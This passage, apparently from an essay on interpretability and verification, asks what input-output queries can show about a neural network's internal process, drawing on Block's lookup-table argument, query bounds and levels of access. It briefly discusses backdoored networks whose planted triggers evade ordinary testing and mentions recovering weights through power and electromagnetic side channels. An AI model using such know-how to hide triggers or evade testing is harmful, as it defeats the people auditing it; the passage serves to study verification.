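Anyone who could see the weights could read the secret values from the biases in seconds. But checking whether two networks are equivalent is hard in general, even with full access to the weights. The same paper constructs two networks that differ only on inputs that encode a subset of given numbers adding up to a target. The weights reveal the numbers and the target, but a tester still has to find such a subset to find an input on which the networks differ.

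The rare-input argument concerns the worst case and doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such networks. It matters most when someone may have planted a trigger, as in the backdoored network that reads house numbers, because they can choose one that ordinary tests will miss.

### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

A finite number of queries can be enough if the tester already knows something about the network. The table lists the earlier bound for automata with two other examples.

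| Known in advance | What the queries guarantee |
|---|---|
| The network behaves like an automaton with at most n states | If an automaton with k states agrees on all strings of length up to n + k − 2, it agrees on all strings |
| The output is a polynomial of degree 2 in d inputs | If another such polynomial agrees on (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 well-chosen inputs, it agrees everywhere |
| There is one input, and neither the network nor the description has a slope steeper than L | If they agree at points a distance h apart, they differ by at most Lh between those points |

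The number of queries needed varies greatly. A quadratic function of 784 pixels takes 308,505 queries, assuming exact arithmetic. The limit on slope works well for one input between 0 and 1, where 101 points give a spacing of 0.01. With ten inputs, a grid with the same spacing has about 10²⁰ points.

A limit on slope would also rule out the secret combination of pixels. If the output could change by at most 0.001 when one pixel becomes slightly brighter, it could not jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring brightness values.

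Outputs alone cannot establish the assumed number of states, type of function or maximum slope. A network whose output has changed smoothly across every query so far may still jump on the next. The tester has to learn these properties in some other way, such as from the network's designer. The designer can provide them without revealing the parameters, so it can still be true that nobody else has to inspect the parameters. But that conclusion then depends on knowledge of how the network works inside, as well as on queries.

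### Block's lookup table

Even if queries determined the whole map, whether a correct map makes a description faithful would still be partly a philosophical question. The philosopher Ned Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that behaviour alone does not determine whether a system is intelligent.

Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour. Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which the machine's side makes sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences, and so on. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers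 thought of every answer in advance.

Block claims that at least one kind of process, looking up stored replies, doesn't amount to intelligence however good the replies are. Block compares a machine that works this way to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that the brilliant moves are no evidence of that person's ability. This doesn't mean that a machine must work as people do. Block thinks it would be chauvinistic to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but processed information differently.

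One objection is that the machine is physically impossible. Block roughly estimates that an hour allows about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the argument concerns what intelligence means, so the machine only has to be logically possible. Another objection is that it would fail any test longer than an hour. Block answers that people also have limits, since nobody could pass a test lasting 500 years. To reply that people would continue indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never died, Block's opponents would have to describe people's internal mechanisms, which they wanted to avoid.

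*Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's conclusion and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. We don't have to settle that dispute to describe neural networks, because looking up an answer and working it out are different processes even when they give the same answers. The rule "output the largest number" predicts the outputs of a lookup table of correct answers as well as it predicts those of a network that compares the numbers, but as an account of the steps, it is wrong about the table.

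### When the process matters

A defender of the first premise can reply that the steps are often irrelevant. If a formula gives the same output as the network for every input, it will always predict the network correctly. An engineer who replaces the network with the formula will see no difference, except perhaps in speed or memory use. Gauderis and colleagues also note that the quality of an explanation depends on the user's goals.

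This reply is sound as long as the network stays the same, but the input-output map doesn't determine what happens when someone changes the network. Suppose we take one small gradient descent step on each clipping network to lower its output at x = 3. In the nested network, the first node is off at this input, so its weights don't change, and the output stays constant for large x. In the parallel network, both nodes are on, so all their weights change, and the output slopes downwards for large x. Even a perfect description of the original map could not have predicted this difference.

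The process also matters when the input-output map is only partly known. This is the case for most networks, because nobody has tested them on every input. After checking a million inputs, a tester has reason to expect correct answers on the rest if the network is known to compare numbers, but not if it is known to look up stored answers.

### Outputs, activations and weights

What a tester can establish depends on what the network's owner makes available.

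| Access | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Winning class | Behavioural faithfulness in the choice of class | The scores and the internal steps |
| Output scores | Behavioural faithfulness in the numerical output | The internal steps, except in special cases |
| Activations, read only | A match between intermediate values on the tested inputs | Whether the network uses those values |
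| Activations that the tester can change | Explanatory faithfulness, including cause and effect, on the tested inputs | Untested inputs and rival descriptions |
| Weights | All of the above, and proofs about whole sets of inputs | Rival descriptions, and properties that are too costly to prove |

The special cases in the second row are networks whose weights the tester can recover. If the architecture is right and the only symmetries are reordering and scaling, each hidden node in the recovered copy matches one in the original, up to a scale factor. The results of interchange interventions on the copy will therefore also hold for the original. Outputs can support explanatory faithfulness here, but only because the tester already knew the architecture.

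Physical measurements can provide information about a network's internals without direct access to its activations or weights. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* describes earlier work that recovered a digit classifier's weights, with an average error of 0.0025, by monitoring a processor's power use. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, a more recent method uses electromagnetic signals to detect which ReLUs are on.

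Having the weights helps only if there is a suitable way to analyse them. In the experiment with the backdoored network, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also compared the weight matrices entry by entry, which distinguished the versions before and after the backdoor less sharply than tensor similarity did. Knowing the weights also doesn't guarantee a unique description, since the small XOR network had many consistent interpretations even though every weight was known.

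### What errors can reveal

A tester who sees only outputs can still learn something about the process from unusual inputs, because different algorithms often fail in different ways. Suppose two networks report whether the number of 1s so far in a string is even or odd. One tracks only whether the number is even or odd, while the other counts the 1s but cannot count beyond 100. Both are right up to 100 1s. After that, the second network gives the same answer after every further 1, so it is wrong half the time. A tester who sees this pattern has good reason to suspect a counter with a limit.

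Trained networks provide similar clues. Transformers' mistakes on long strings in the same even-or-odd task are hard to reconcile with a two-state rule, which works equally well at any length. The steadily growing automata for balanced parentheses suggested a counter.

This is indirect evidence, and it depends on which algorithms the tester has thought of. A third network might store the correct answer for every string with up to 100 ones and give one fixed answer for all strings with more, and it would make the same mistakes as the counter. Errors can rule out an algorithm that would not have made them, but they cannot distinguish between algorithms that make the same ones. If one network sorts lists by repeatedly swapping neighbours, another sorts them by merging shorter sorted lists, and neither ever makes a mistake, their answers contain no evidence about which method either one uses.
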